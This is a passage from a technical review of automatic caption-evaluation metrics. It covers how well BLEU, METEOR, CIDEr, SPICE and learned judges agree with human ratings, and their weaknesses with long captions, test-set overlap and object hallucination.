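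The anchors failed for some captions in Zhang and colleagues' case studies. Overlap metrics underrated captions that were correct but worded differently from the references, or that contained a misspelt word. Every metric shown except CIDEr placed one correct and specific caption at the top. Zhang and colleagues chose most of these cases from the largest disagreements with people, so the cases don't show how common such errors are.

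### Rankings that the test sets can't settle

Many differences between metrics are smaller than the uncertainty in the test sets. To measure this uncertainty, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of images from each set, with replacement, and recalculated the differences. They also corrected for the large number of comparisons, because some would look significant by chance.

The eight best metrics on each set form 28 pairs. With all samples included, Polaris could tell apart the metrics in 12 of these pairs, Spica in 10 and Nebula in only 1. The sets are large, but many of their samples are lowest-rated captions or repeated ratings of the same caption, which help little in ranking good metrics.

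The order of the overlap metrics is also uncertain. Among Nebula captions rated above the lowest score, METEOR ranks 20th, with a 95% interval from 15th to 23rd, and BLEU-4 ranks 26th, with an interval from 23rd to 29th. On Polaris, BLEU-4 ranks 28th but could be anywhere from 26th to 31st, so its small lead over the few metrics below it means little.

The recent collections provide the least evidence about how well metrics rank two captions for the same image. Polaris has only 539 such pairs with different human ratings, and Spica has 308. ROUGE-L agreed with people on 64.1% of the Polaris pairs and the best judge on 72.8%, but ROUGE-L's rank could be anywhere from 19th to 31st. None of the differences among the top eight metrics was significant on either set.

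Flickr8k-Expert has 14,605 pairs of this kind, enough to give much more reliable results. METEOR ordered 74.1% of them correctly and ROUGE-L 68.9%, while a version of Rigel that uses the references reached 86.5%. But more than half of the samples in this collection have the lowest rating, so many of the pairs probably include a caption that obviously doesn't match the image. These figures therefore also reflect both how well a metric spots wrong captions and how well it ranks acceptable ones.

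As with PASCAL-50S, results for Nebula differ between papers. Hirano and colleagues corrected annotation errors in Nebula and report a tau-c of 44.1 for BLEU, while Kim and colleagues report 40.4 for BLEU-4. The two papers' results for ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr differ by less than one point, so the corrections alone probably don't explain the gap for BLEU.

### Test captions that learned metrics have already seen

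Unlike BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr, many newer metrics are trained on ratings of captions. Zhang and colleagues found that Spica's training set contains 68% of the Polaris test samples, nearly always with identical ratings. Nebula's training set contains 50% of them. A metric trained on either collection has therefore been trained on many of the answers to the Polaris test.

Whether this inflates a metric's results depends on the metric and the training data. Hirano and colleagues trained Pearl on Spica. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on the full set, its tau on Polaris was 61.3, but after they removed the duplicated samples, it was 57.6. The first result would have put Pearl ahead of every ranked metric, while the second puts it 12th.

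Most of the difference seems to come from memorization. Training on the duplicates raised Pearl's tau by about 6.5 points on the samples it had seen, but by only about 1.2 on images not in its training set. The advantage on the duplicated samples also grew with every pass through the training data. Hirano and colleagues did not report a Polaris result for Pearl, so this doesn't affect their published figures.

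Any inflation for DENEB, a metric trained on Nebula, was less than one point. Nebula stores each caption once with its average rating, while Spica repeats it for every rating, so Pearl's training included each duplicated caption about six times as often. Zhang and colleagues also found that simple models memorized less than neural networks.

Kim and colleagues' judge and *BEiTScore* were both trained on the Polaris and Nebula training sets, and both papers report results on the Polaris and Nebula test sets. Kim and colleagues' training files contain half of the Polaris test samples and about a quarter of the Nebula test samples. Zhang and colleagues did not retrain either metric and don't claim that either metric's results are inflated. But the two metrics' leads over CIDEr are more trustworthy on the two Flickr8k collections, because none of the three training sets contains any of those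 test captions.

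## Agreement with people on whole systems

Researchers mostly use caption scores to compare systems, so they average each system's scores over thousands of images. Averaging makes a metric more reliable if its mistakes on single captions are random, but not if the same mistake affects all of a system's captions. Let x_si be the score of system s on image i:

$$x_{si} = q_s + b_s + e_{si}$$

Here q_s is the quality that people see in the system's captions, b_s is a bias common to all those captions, and e_si is an error that varies from image to image. Averaging over n images divides the typical size of the error by √n and leaves the bias unchanged.

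Suppose people rate system A 0.02 higher than system B on the metric's scale, and the metric's error on each caption has a standard deviation of 0.3. A's caption gets the higher score on a single image only about 52% of the time, but A's average over 5,000 images is higher more than 99.9% of the time. If B's wording is closer to the references, and this adds 0.03 to each of its scores, B's average over those images is higher about 95% of the time. A larger test set would make this wrong result more likely.

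Vedantam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between CIDEr's win counts and the workers', the most favourable result for an overlap metric. They compared only five systems, but the 95% interval is roughly 0.72 to 1.00, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the correlation.

A bigger limitation is that the workers judged similarity to human captions, which is also what CIDEr measures. If both unfairly favor typical wording, the correlation can't reveal it. Also, none of the five competitors was a person.

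### The 2015 COCO challenge

In spring 2015, 15 teams entered a captioning challenge on the COCO images, and human judges assessed the entries. *Show and Tell*, which describes Google's entry, reports that the organisers chose CIDEr to rank the teams. *Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning* (2018) says the ranking was based on the judges' answers to two questions about overall quality. Both accounts could be true if the public leaderboard was sorted by CIDEr and the judges decided the final result.

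Machines had already begun to outscore people on the server. Fang, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back*, describe a Microsoft system that detects likely words in an image, builds many sentences from them and picks the best one. Its scores on the test images, beside those of the human captions that Chen and colleagues collected for comparison, were:

| Score | System, 5 references | People, 5 references | System, 40 references | People, 40 references |
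|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.695 | 0.663 | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.291 | 0.217 | 0.567 | 0.471 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.519 | 0.484 | 0.662 | 0.626 |
| METEOR | 0.247 | 0.252 | 0.331 | 0.335 |
| CIDEr-D | 0.912 | 0.854 | 0.925 | 0.910 |

Counting BLEU-2 and BLEU-3, the system equalled or beat people on 12 of 14 scores. METEOR accounts for both exceptions.

Human judges gave a different result when Fang and colleagues showed them an image with the system's caption and a human-written one, in random order. Five people judged each pair. They preferred the system's caption in 7.8% of comparisons, rated the two equal in 26.2%, and preferred the human caption in the remaining two-thirds or so.

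They also had people judge earlier versions of the system, and these results are more favourable to BLEU. The scores below are multiplied by 100 and use four references:

| Captions by | BLEU-4 | METEOR | Judged at least as good as a human caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 16.9 | 18.9 | 12.3% |
| With confidence scores for detected words | 20.1 | 20.5 | 20.8% |
| With a check of each sentence against the image | 21.1 | 20.7 | 23.3% |
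| Final version, with a stronger image network | 25.7 | 23.6 | 34.0% |
| People | 19.3 | 24.1 | – |

BLEU ranks the four versions in the same order as the judges did, so it would have been a useful guide while the team was developing the system. But it also ranks human captions below those of the second version, which judges considered worse than a human caption almost four times out of five. The four versions share a style, so any bias from that style cancels when BLEU compares them with one another, but not when it compares them with human captions. Part of the bias may come from the system's last step, which picks sentences using weights the team had tuned to raise BLEU.

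Google's results were similar. *Show and Tell* reports that the competition version of its system scored 32.1 on BLEU-4 and 99.8 on CIDEr for COCO images, both well above the human scores. Raters scored captions of Flickr8k images from 1 to 4. An earlier version of the system averaged 2.37 and human captions averaged 3.89, although their BLEU-1 scores were fairly close, at 63 and 70.

Among the 16 sets of captions on the challenge leaderboard, the captions written by people ranked 13th on BLEU-4, 11th on ROUGE, sixth on CIDEr and third on METEOR. The metrics still agreed closely with one another. Their correlations with CIDEr were 0.87 for BLEU-4, 0.91 for ROUGE and 0.98 for METEOR.

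### How a typical caption can outscore a person's

A captioning system usually outputs a sentence that its model rates as highly probable, so it tends to use the most common wording. A person writes just one of the many captions that people might write. Suppose that at some point in a description, a share p_i of writers would choose wording i. A person's choice then matches that of a randomly chosen reference writer with probability

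$$\sum_i p_i^2 \;\le\; \max_i p_i$$

The right-hand side is the probability of a match for a system that always picks the most common wording. This probability is never lower than the person's, and it is higher whenever some wordings are more common than others.

If 60% of writers use one wording and 10% use each of four others, a system that always uses the most common wording matches a reference 60% of the time, and a person matches 40% of the time. The relative gap grows with longer n-grams. Over four such choices in a row, the system matches 13% of the time and the person 2.6%. With five references, the system has about a 50% chance of matching at least one, and the person about 11%.

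In real sentences, the choice of one word affects the next, so these figures are only illustrative. But they suggest why human captions did worst on BLEU-4, which depends on four-word matches. METEOR counts matches between single words and some synonyms, so an unusual phrase lowers the score less.

Google's system chose very typical sentences. *Show and Tell* reports that the system's top caption appeared word for word in the training data 80% of the time. A caption like "a man holding a frisbee in his hand" fits many photographs and resembles many references. A person is more likely to mention what sets a photograph apart, which the five reference writers may have left out or described in other words. The same thing happened with later systems in the THumB study, where BLEU ranked people last although raters ranked them first.

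### Did the scores rank the entries as the judges did?

Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, compared the metrics with the judges' verdicts on all 15 challenge entries and on the human captions. The organisers had collected 255,000 answers to five questions. The main one asked whether a caption was at least as good as one written by a person. Others asked for ratings of correctness and detail from 1 to 5. The Pearson correlations over the 16 sets of captions were as follows, with an asterisk where the p-value is below 0.05:

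| Metric | At least as good as a human caption | Correctness | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.05 | 0.58* | −0.63* |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.65* | −0.55* |
| CIDEr | 0.43 | 0.81* | −0.21 |
| METEOR | 0.53* | 0.86* | −0.10 |
| SPICE | 0.88* | 0.89* | 0.46 |

How well the metrics agree with people depends heavily on what people are asked to judge. CIDEr and METEOR correlate well with human judgements of correctness, but much less with judgements of overall quality. Systems that produce more detailed captions tend to score lower on BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L. Anderson and colleagues write that only SPICE rewards detail, although its correlation with judgements of detail is 0.46, with a p-value of 0.07.

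With only sixteen data points, these correlations are very uncertain. The 95% interval is roughly −0.08 to 0.76 for CIDEr's 0.43 and 0.05 to 0.81 for METEOR's 0.53, so the challenge doesn't show which of the two agrees better with human judgement. The interval for SPICE's 0.88 is about 0.68 to 0.96.

The human captions also have a large effect on these correlations. A hypothetical metric might rank 15 evenly spaced systems perfectly but give human captions only an average score. If people place the human captions three times as far above the average as the best system, the metric's correlation with their judgements drops from 1 to 0.64. At five times as far, it drops to 0.44, about the same as CIDEr's result. A correlation of 0.43 could therefore come from a metric that ranks systems well but compares their captions poorly with human ones.

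SPICE was the only metric to rank the human captions first. In Anderson and colleagues' analysis, which used 1,000 of the images, CIDEr ranked them seventh and METEOR fourth. CIDEr and METEOR probably misranked some of the machine systems too, because only SPICE identified the judges' five best systems.

SPICE scores can be broken down by type of content, which helps show where human captions were better. On number words, human captions scored 0.095 and the best system 0.033. On colours, the best system scored 0.063 and human captions 0.055. Most systems counted poorly, but a caption can leave out numbers and still share long phrases with the references.

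SPICE's advantage nearly disappears on single captions, where it agrees with the Flickr8k expert ratings only slightly better than CIDEr does. The two tests used different captions, but the contrast fits the distinction between random error and bias. Two metrics can have about the same random error on single captions and still differ greatly in their bias for or against a system's style.

### Captions with hundreds of words

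Current models often write captions much longer than one sentence. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) reports an average length of 257 tokens (words or parts of words) for one model and 412 after further training. COCO's reference captions average about ten words.

When a caption and a reference differ by d words, CIDEr-D's length penalty multiplies their similarity by

$$e^{-d^2/(2\cdot 6^2)} = e^{-d^2/72}$$

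| Difference in words | Length factor |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.004 |
| 30 | 0.000004 |

Under CIDEr-D, a caption ten words longer than the reference loses three-quarters of its score even if it is otherwise perfect, and one twenty words longer loses nearly all of it. A system that writes paragraphs therefore cannot score well on COCO by this measure.

The other metrics are less strict. Suppose a 100-word caption contains all the words of a ten-word reference in order, and none of its other words match. Its BLEU-1 is 0.10 and its ROUGE-L is 0.21. If all words had equal weight, its METEOR 1.5 F_mean would be about 0.43 before the penalty for word order, because METEOR weights recall much more heavily than precision.

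A low score on a long caption doesn't show whether the extra words are wrong. An accurate description of the beach photograph might be "a brown dog runs across the wet sand while small waves break behind it and two people watch from a wooden pier". It contains one whole reference, but its BLEU-4 is 0.31, and the length factor limits its CIDEr-D to 0.55 out of 10. The caption that wrongly puts the dog in a street scored 0.81 on BLEU-4 and 3.9 on CIDEr-D.

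Replacing the last seven words with the false statement "three children play in a red boat" leaves BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L unchanged and hardly changes CIDEr-D, because none of the new content appears in the references. Researchers could separate the effects of length and error by having all the systems produce captions of the same length, or by having people check each statement.

### When experts prefer the captions with low scores

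*Evaluating Remote Sensing Image Captions Beyond Metric Biases* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of captions being penalised for their style. It compares captions of aerial images from six models, some general and others further trained on captions from this field. For each image, remote sensing researchers ranked three captions by accuracy and completeness, detail, and spatial relations, without knowing which model had written them.

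Every overlap metric correlated negatively with the experts' rankings. Kendall's tau-b, multiplied by 100, was −43.6 for CIDEr, −31.3 for ROUGE, −21.7 for METEOR and −16.3 for BLEU-4. It was 25.8 for the image-based CLIPScore.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues explain that the references are short and leave out much of what the images show. The specially trained models learn to write in the same brief style, while the general models give more detail, so their captions match the references less. If errors had caused the general models' low scores, the experts should have marked those captions down too. But the experts' criteria favoured detail, so people who wanted a brief label for each image might have agreed more with the metrics.

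Readers can also have good reasons to dislike a style. In *RubiCap* (2026), annotators compared captions from several current models and found one model's captions hard to read as image descriptions because they were usually long and full of headings and nested bullet points. Other models wrote more for busy scenes and less for simple ones. A metric that lowers the score of every long caption penalizes both the heavily formatted captions and those that are long because the scene is busy.

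### Would longer references solve the problem?

An obvious remedy is to compare long captions with long references. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested this with photographs that each had a long, carefully written human description. Annotators made 6,522 comparisons between pairs of captions, which came from 14 models and from people, and spent an average of 142 seconds on each comparison. The instructions were to penalise invented objects severely and not to favour a caption just for being longer.

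The strongest models, such as GPT-4o, matched or surpassed the human descriptions. In 2015, people clearly preferred human captions to those of the higher-scoring system, so the new ranking comes from a real change in the captions, not from the metrics.

Cheng and colleagues then replaced the annotators' choices with each metric's and ranked the models again. Agreement on single pairs is the share of comparisons with the same outcome, including ties:

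| Metric | Agreement on single pairs | Spearman's rho for the ranking of models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge, with the reference | 0.627 | 0.943 |
| VDC-Score | 0.557 | 0.890 |
| METEOR | 0.576 | 0.785 |
| The longer caption wins | 0.585 | 0.710 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.474 | 0.424 |
| SPICE | 0.417 | 0.275 |
| CIDEr | 0.384 | −0.279 |

Two annotators agreed on 68.3% of the pairs. With so few models, a rho between about −0.5 and 0.5 could easily be due to chance, so the results do not show that CIDEr's or BLEU-4's ranking is related to the human one. SPICE's rho was also in this range, although SPICE had done very well in 2015.

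METEOR did much better, but a rule that picks the longer caption did about as well. Much of METEOR's success may come from favoring longer captions, since a longer caption covers more of a long reference.

VDC-Score turns the reference into questions and answers and uses a language model to check them against the caption. It agreed with annotators on slightly fewer individual pairs than METEOR, but its ranking of the models was closer to theirs. Cheng and colleagues attribute such differences to bias. They compared each model's share of wins under a metric with its share under human judgement, and found an average gap of 8.2 percentage points for METEOR and 4.4 for GPT-4o as a judge. GPT-4o's remaining disagreements with people were more random, so they mostly cancelled out.

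Matsuda, Wada and colleagues (2025), in *VELA*, tested the same remedy on single captions and asked about three qualities separately. Their candidates came from ten models and averaged 101 words, and the references averaged 131. At least three people rated each caption. The table gives Kendall's tau-c, multiplied by 100, for each of two test sets:

| Judge | Thoroughness | Correctness | Fluency |
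|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 28.6 and 32.0 | 2.4 and −10.1 | 25.5 and −3.5 |
| CIDEr | −7.0 and 4.0 | 6.7 and −3.4 | 4.4 and 1.9 |
| GPT-4o, without references | 54.1 and 43.6 | 36.8 and 37.3 | 20.9 and 25.2 |
| Individual people | 56.1 and 48.9 | 46.6 and 52.6 | 24.5 and 24.4 |

The two sets contain only 206 captions in total, so a value within about 13 points of zero could be due to chance. All of CIDEr's results fall within that range, as do BLEU's for correctness. BLEU agrees somewhat with people on thoroughness. Its brevity penalty may partly explain this, because most candidates were probably shorter than their references and the shortest would tend to be the least thorough.

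CIDEr's failure with long references is partly due to its length penalty. If Matsuda and colleagues used the usual COCO code, a 101-word caption with a 131-word reference would get a length factor of about 0.000004. People would hardly notice this difference in length, but CIDEr-D penalises 30 missing words in a long description as heavily as 30 extra words in a short one. CIDEr-R, which neither study tested, measures the difference relative to the reference's length and would give a factor of 0.95.

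Both studies also had only one human description per image, so CIDEr had no consensus to measure. Dozens of long references might help, but they would be expensive to collect, and people writing 130 words each have far more chances to choose different details than people writing ten.

Long video captions present the same difficulty. In *TimeChat-Captioner* (2026), three experts compared captions from five systems without knowing which system wrote each one. Excluding ties, CIDEr agreed with the experts on 47.5% of 122 pairs and METEOR on 55.7%, neither clearly different from guessing. A metric that uses a language model to compare the captions agreed on 77.9%. Across the five systems, the correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.44 for CIDEr (p = 0.46) and 0.17 for METEOR (p = 0.79). These correlations give almost no evidence about which metric ranks systems better.

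## Why shared words and caption quality come apart

An overlap metric can measure how good a caption is only if four assumptions hold:

- A good caption says what people say about the image.
- The references cover what people may reasonably say.
- Shared n-grams show shared meaning.
- Each mismatch lowers the score about as much as it matters to a reader.

All four metrics are fairly reliable when a caption belongs to a different picture, because it shares few important words with the references and its mismatches with them are serious errors. They are much less reliable when two captions both describe the right picture, where they agree least with human judgement.

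### Details that nobody mentioned

Suppose the beach photograph also shows a sign warning of strong currents. The most useful caption for someone who wants to swim there might be "a dog is running on the beach past a sign warning of strong currents". Neither reference mentions the sign, so none of the last seven words count as matches and the BLEU-4 is 0.43. Without those words, the caption would be identical to the second reference and score 1.

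A larger set of references might not help, because their writers don't know who will read the caption. COCO's writers had instructions to skip unimportant details, so most might reasonably have skipped a small sign.

Disagreements of this kind are common in real data. When Berger and colleagues examined captions that individual metrics had scored wrongly, they often found that the candidate and the references described different things, as with the blanket that no reference mentioned. People tended to give such captions middling ratings. Berger and colleagues think this is because the captions are accurate but may leave out what the raters would have chosen to describe. If so, typical content affects human ratings too, but less than it affects metric scores. Berger and colleagues expect the problem to be especially relevant in other languages, because speakers of different languages tend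 to mention different things.

Results from the 2015 COCO challenge also suggest that the metrics measure similarity to human captions better than they measure quality. Judges assessed whether a caption was at least as good as a human one and, separately, whether it was similar to a human description. In Anderson and colleagues' analysis, CIDEr's correlation with the judgements was 0.65 for similarity and 0.43 for quality. METEOR's was 0.74 and 0.53, and BLEU-4's was 0.30 and 0.05. Each figure is very uncertain because there were only 16 sets of captions, but every overlap metric correlated better with similarity than with quality.

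### What a handful of references leave out

Elliott and Keller print two captions that had low METEOR scores although experts gave them full marks for accuracy. One is the caption about football players and officials, printed beside a reference that describes a player's shirt and raised hands. The writers described the same photograph but chose different details. An additional reference that mentioned the officials would have raised the caption's score.

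The other is the caption about a bicycle stunt, whose reference is more specific and describes a BMX biker. The caption was written for a different photograph, and a retrieval system matched it to this one. Its general wording made it true of both photographs but also meant it shared few words with the reference.

FOIL pairs true captions with copies in which one noun is wrong, and these pairs can be used to estimate how often references miss a correct word. *Mutual Information Divergence* (2022) reports that the original word appears in a single reference by another writer about 67% of the time, and in at least one of four such references about 87% of the time. So in about 13% of cases, one person used a correct word that none of the other four writers did.

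If every such word had a 67% chance of appearing in each reference, it would be absent from all four references only about 1% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because that chance varies from word to word. Extra references quickly cover the common words but are slow to cover the rest.

Reasonable captions vary even more when writers have different purposes. Berger and colleagues show a photograph with several valid captions that share no content words. One would suit Lego's Instagram account, and another a travel guide. Longer captions also vary more because their writers make more choices. *CapProbe* (2026), which tests detailed captions by asking questions about the whole scene, calls overlap metrics particularly unsuitable for such captions because valid descriptions may share few n-grams.

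### Same words, different meaning

Anderson and colleagues describe n-gram overlap as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for two sentences to have the same meaning. They illustrate this with two pairs of captions from COCO:

- "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" describe different pictures but share five consecutive words.
- "A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" and "The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it" describe the same picture but have no words in common.

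With the caption about the girl as the only reference, the caption about the giraffe has a BLEU-4 of 0.42 and a ROUGE-L of 0.63. The second pair scores 0 on both metrics. METEOR might match "veggies" with "vegetables", but it would still miss most of the shared meaning.

Two captions can also contain the same words and differ in meaning. If the reference is "a brown dog and a white cat", the candidate "a white dog and a brown cat" has a BLEU-1 of 1, although both colours are wrong. *CapProbe* lists this as something overlap metrics cannot evaluate, along with negation and the relations between objects. Using longer n-grams helps somewhat, since these captions share no 4-gram, but it also lowers the scores of accurate captions with a different word order.

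In *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning*, Kilickaya and colleagues made small changes to one caption to see how the scores responded. The reference described a man who was wearing a red life jacket and sitting in a canoe on a lake:

| Candidate | BLEU | ROUGE | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference without "red", and with "in a small boat" for "sitting in a canoe" | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 2.19 |
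| The same, with "guy" for "man" and "vest" for "jacket" | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| The same as the first, with "at sunset" added | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 2.01 |
| The same as the first, but starting with "in a small boat on a lake" | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1.32 |

The two synonyms barely change the meaning, but they lower CIDEr by 70% and BLEU by more than half. Even METEOR, which has a synonym matcher, falls by 39%. Adding "at sunset" hardly changes any of the scores, though it would make the caption false if the photograph showed the lake at noon.

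### Small mismatches with serious consequences

The caption that puts the dog in a street has a BLEU-4 of 0.81 because only one of its seven words is wrong. That word makes the whole caption false, but BLEU-4 counts it only as an unmatched word.

People consider some errors more serious than others. Van Miltenburg, Lu and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Gradations of Error Severity in Automatic Image Descriptions* that metrics based only on textual similarity can't capture these differences, which they think explains at least part of the metrics' poor correlation with human judgement. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended their experiment to compare people with language models, using descriptions with a controlled error in a person's age, gender, clothing type or clothing colour.

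BLEU-4 also gives these four kinds of error different scores, but for reasons unrelated to their severity. Take the invented reference "the young woman in a red coat walks her dog":

| Error | BLEU-4 | BLEU-4 if both sentences start with "in a red coat" |
|---|---|---|
| Age: "young" becomes "old" | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Gender: "woman" becomes "man" | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Clothing colour: "red" becomes "blue" | 0.66 | 0.71 |
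| Clothing type: "coat" becomes "dress" | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The score depends on how many n-grams contain the wrong word, so rearranging the sentence changes which error lowers it most. ROUGE-L is 0.90 in all eight cases. CIDEr would penalize the errors by how rare the words are in the collection, which is also a poor guide to how much the errors matter.

Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *REO-Relevance, Extraness, Omission*, give an example in which a serious error does not lower a caption's score. The references describe men coaching children on a soccer field. One candidate is "Two men are teaching kids football in a shopping mall with many stores", and the other is "Two men are teaching football". BLEU-4 is 0.00 for both. CIDEr is 0.05 for the caption with the imaginary shopping mall and 0.00 for the one that only leaves out the children.

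Jiang and colleagues also conclude that people penalize extra and missing information more than they reward relevant content, but the evidence for this is thin. On the Composite ratings, their measure of omissions had a tau of 0.533 and their measure of relevance 0.502. On another set of ratings, relevance had the higher tau, at 0.313 compared with 0.291 for omissions.

No fixed set of penalties could suit every purpose, because people may rank the same texts differently depending on what they are asked to judge. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, studied 25 metrics on six text-generation tasks. People's ratings for different qualities, such as fluency and coverage, were often uncorrelated with each other, and for most tasks no metric correlated well with the ratings for every quality. The metrics' scores also disagreed with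 people's when the researchers made simple changes to the texts.

### Do the scores rise when people correct a caption?

The Reformulations collection provides a direct test. In *Improving Image Captioning by Mimicking Human Reformulation Feedback at Inference-time*, Berger, Abend and colleagues (2025) had three models caption 1,405 images from COCO and Flickr30k. They then asked people to correct any errors, including missing key elements, while changing as little as possible. The average edit distance was 4.79 words. The researchers checked 100 of the changed captions and found all the changes valid.

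Berger and colleagues' survey reports how often each metric scored the correction higher than the original:

| Metric | What it compares the caption with | Correction scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | references | 49.8% |
| ROUGE | references | 53.1% |
| CIDEr | references | 54.3% |
| BLEU-1 | references | 56.0% |
| METEOR | references | 66.3% |
| SPICE | references | 67.6% |
| MPNetScore | references | 72.7% |
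| RefCLIPScore | image and references | 74.9% |
| CLIPScore | image | 80.8% |

Guessing would give 50%. With 4,344 pairs, chance alone could easily move a result by about 1.5 percentage points, so BLEU-4 does no better than guessing, while ROUGE and CIDEr do only slightly better.

The kinds of correction people made help to explain these results. In the sample of 100, they added information to 73 captions, replaced something in 43 and removed something from six. Added information produces more matches if the references mention it. Otherwise, the new words lower the caption's precision, and its score can fall even though the caption is better.

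METEOR weights recall much more heavily than precision, so unmatched additions lower a caption's score only slightly. This probably explains some of its lead over the other overlap metrics. But since most corrections add words, a rule that always chose the longer caption might also do well, so METEOR's 66.3% isn't clear evidence that it detects errors. CLIPScore may benefit from added detail too, but it also uses the image. Adding references lowers its result from 80.8% to 74.9%, as one would expect if the references often lack the details that people added.

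Kilickaya and colleagues tested captions with more obvious errors, using 15,548 pairs from an earlier study based on Flickr30k. Some of the wrong captions were correct ones with the main person or the scene replaced at random, such as "in a small boat on takeoff" for "in a small boat on a lake". Others came from different images but mentioned a similar person or scene. Each correct caption in turn served as the reference, and the test was whether the image's other correct captions scored higher than the wrong ones:

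| Wrong caption | BLEU | ROUGE | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene replaced | 62% | 63% | 69% | 83% |
| Person replaced | 73% | 78% | 77% | 78% |
| Another image's caption, similar scene | 79% | 79% | 85% | 81% |
| Another image's caption, similar person | 78% | 78% | 85% | 83% |

All four metrics did better than chance, but BLEU still scored the wrong caption at least as high as the right one in 38% of the pairs with a replaced scene. CIDEr did much better on these pairs, probably because it gives more weight to rarer words, and a word such as "lake" is rarer than "man".

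In a recent test on long video descriptions, BLEU-4 and a simplified CIDEr were close to chance at distinguishing accepted descriptions from rejected ones. Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, had six current models describe 196 short clips. Annotators accepted 752 of the 1,144 descriptions in the final data, and rejected and corrected the other 392. The researchers scored each description against the accepted or corrected versions of the other models' descriptions of the same clip. The probability that an accepted description scored higher than a rejected one was 0.510 for BLEU-4 and 0.528 for the simplified CIDEr, which had no clipping or length penalty. Both 95% intervals include 0.5, the value expected by chance.

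A wrong description often differed from a right one by only a few words. A typical description had about 85 words. Corrections kept a median of 93.5% of the model's words, and about a third of them changed fewer than six. In one clip, a model described small dark objects as rolling towards the foreground when they were rolling towards the background. Even accepted descriptions had an average BLEU-4 of only 0.358 against the others, so the score could not easily separate the few words that made a description wrong from the many harmless differences in wording.

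Like the overlap metrics, a language model that was given the video and listed defects did poorly, reaching only 0.558. Khedia and colleagues didn't have two people annotate the same descriptions independently, so some of the verdicts may be unreliable.

### Objects that aren't in the picture

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, studied one serious error in detail: naming an object that is absent from the image. They call this *object hallucination* and measure it with two rates, which they named CHAIR:

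$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions that mention an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The rates cover 80 types of object that COCO's makers labelled in the images. An object counts as present if it appears in either these labels or the image's reference captions. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because people often leave objects out of their captions, while the labels omit some things that people mention, such as a coffee table. With either source alone, the rates were higher because some objects that were in the image counted as absent.

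Depending on the model, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions for the usual COCO test images mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture. These objects were most often furniture, and for nearly all the models the most common was a dining table, often mentioned after words such as "sitting" or "top". A model that has learned what people usually write can therefore produce a typical phrase that is false for a particular picture.

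In one photograph, a woman is talking on a phone. Two models described her:

| Caption | CIDEr | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| "A woman is talking on a cell phone" | 0.54 | 0.26 |

There is no bench, but CIDEr scores the first caption much higher. METEOR gets this pair right by a small margin.

Rohrbach and colleagues also prevented a model from using words for absent objects, then compared its captions with those it wrote without the restriction. For a picture of a bedroom without a cat, the unrestricted model wrote "A cat is sitting on a bed in a room". The restricted model wrote "A bed with a blanket and a pillow on it". CIDEr, multiplied by 100, was higher for the caption with the cat (69.7) than for the accurate one (52.5).

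These examples are more extreme than the overall pattern. All the overlap metrics penalize unmatched words, and captions that mention only objects in the image tend to score higher. But the link is weak, and a caption that mentions an absent object can still score well if enough of its other words match. Across three models, the correlation between a caption's score and whether it mentioned only objects in the image ranged from 0.19 to 0.26 for CIDEr and from 0.17 to 0.24 for METEOR.

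The scores are more informative about whole models. Among six models trained in the standard way, the one with the lowest CIDEr (90.8) mentioned absent objects in 17.7% of its captions, compared with 8.3% for the one with the highest (113.7). But the model with the fewest such captions (7.4%) had a CIDEr of 105.1, lower than two of the others.

Human ratings confirm that the metrics don't fully account for whether a caption mentions objects absent from the image. Workers rated captions from five models for each of 500 images on a scale of 1 to 5. Adding one point to the metric score of each caption that mentioned no absent objects raised CIDEr's average correlation with these ratings from 0.282 to 0.321, and METEOR's from 0.269 to 0.299.

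### What the usual remedies repair

Defenders of overlap metrics would be partly right to blame many of these failures on using too few references, matching words too literally or trusting scores for single captions.

*More references* help when a candidate caption includes something reasonable that the first few writers left out or worded differently. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) tested this on FOIL by raising the number of references from one to four. ROUGE-L's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 79.3% and METEOR's from 78.8% to 85.4%, and BLEU-4 and CIDEr improved too.

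The figures from *Mutual Information Divergence* suggest a limit to this improvement. Suppose a metric always chose the true caption when the original word appeared in a reference, and otherwise guessed. Its accuracy would be

$$0.67 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.33) \approx 0.84 \ \text{ with one reference}, \qquad 0.87 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.13) \approx 0.94 \ \text{ with four}$$

CIDEr is already close to these figures, at 82.5% and 90.6%. Most of its remaining errors could come from words that no reference contains. Adding references also doesn't make a formula penalize a serious error more than a harmless one.

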